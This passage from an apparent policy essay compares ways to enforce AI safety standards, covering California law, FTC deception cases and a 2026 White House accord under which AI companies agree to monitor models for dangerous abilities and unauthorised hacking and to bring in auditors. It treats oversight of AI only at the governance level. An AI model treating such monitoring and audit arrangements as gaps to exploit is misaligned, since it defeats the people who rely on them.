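If a multi-stakeholder body wrote a good standard for testing models, developers could adopt it in their frameworks and auditors could check that they followed it. California's earlier safety law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national, international and industry standards. A developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A voluntary standard would therefore become enforceable against any large developer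 that committed to it in its framework, without the legislature having to review the standard. But a developer could still meet the disclosure requirement by choosing undemanding standards, and $1 million is a small sum to a company that trains frontier models.

### Punishing false claims

Even where no AI law applies, a company that falsely claims to follow a standard can face legal action. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC can use it against a company that breaks a public promise to its customers.

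The best precedent comes from privacy. From 2000 to 2015, American companies that handled Europeans' data could sign up to a set of principles called Safe Harbor. Joining was voluntary, but members had to declare their membership publicly. The FTC brought dozens of cases over false claims, mostly against companies that still claimed to be members after their membership had lapsed. An official could discover a lapse by checking a list, but it takes much more work to show that a member isn't following the principles.

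The FTC has also acted against false claims about AI. Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53 per cent accurate on general text, and the company agreed to stop making claims it couldn't support. This is encouraging for anyone who wants standards for reporting test results, because a precise claim is easier to disprove than a promise to be responsible.

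A developer can avoid deception law by promising nothing. For a first offence, the FTC generally gets an order against the company and can seek large fines only if the company breaks it. Mueller and Yoo are right that governments can enforce voluntary commitments this way, but enforcement works best when customers insist that companies make them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

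Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The government didn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Civil society and independent engineers have no role in writing the standards, so the accord lacks much of what makes a process multi-stakeholder. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

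The accord has moved quickly, however. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet these deadlines, outside auditors will be at work about a year before Illinois requires them. But the accord itself has no way to enforce its terms against a company that misses a deadline or dismisses an auditor who finds something embarrassing. The FTC could act if the company misled its customers about what it had done.

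### Speed, independence and changing versions

The routes divide the work differently, and each has its own cost:

| Route | Who writes? | Who checks? | Who punishes? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIR/SHAKEN | IETF and industry groups | Phone companies and the FCC | FCC | Regulators gain control over private definitions |
| EU harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Mostly the company, then national authorities | National authorities | Years of delay |
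| EU code of practice | Experts chosen by the AI Office | AI Office | Commission | Drafters depend on a public authority |
| SB 813 | State agency, with working groups | Recognised auditors, if a developer hires one | Nobody, for ignoring a standard | Little legal force |
| SB 315 | Legislators set duties, developers write frameworks | Auditors hired by developers | State | Developers shape their own obligations |
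| Deception law | Whoever wrote the standard a company claims to follow | FTC | FTC and courts | Silence is safe |
| White House accord | The companies | Auditors hired by the companies | Nobody directly | No outside voice in the standards |

A legislature that adopts a private standard also has to decide what happens when the private body revises it. It can adopt one dated version, as the Commission did with EN 18286:2026. Lawmakers then know exactly what they have approved, but even as the technology changes, the legal version stays the same until an official approves a new one. American federal agencies likewise may incorporate only a specific edition of a private standard into their rules.

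The alternative is for the law to adopt whatever version of the standard is current. This would suit AI much better, since a test that developers have learned to pass needs replacing quickly. But the private body could then change the law by itself, and if its members were mostly AI companies, they could loosen their own obligations.

A legislature could compromise by letting the private body update only the tests and giving a regulator, say, 60 days to object. The tests could then change several times a year, as long as the regulator employed enough people who understood them.
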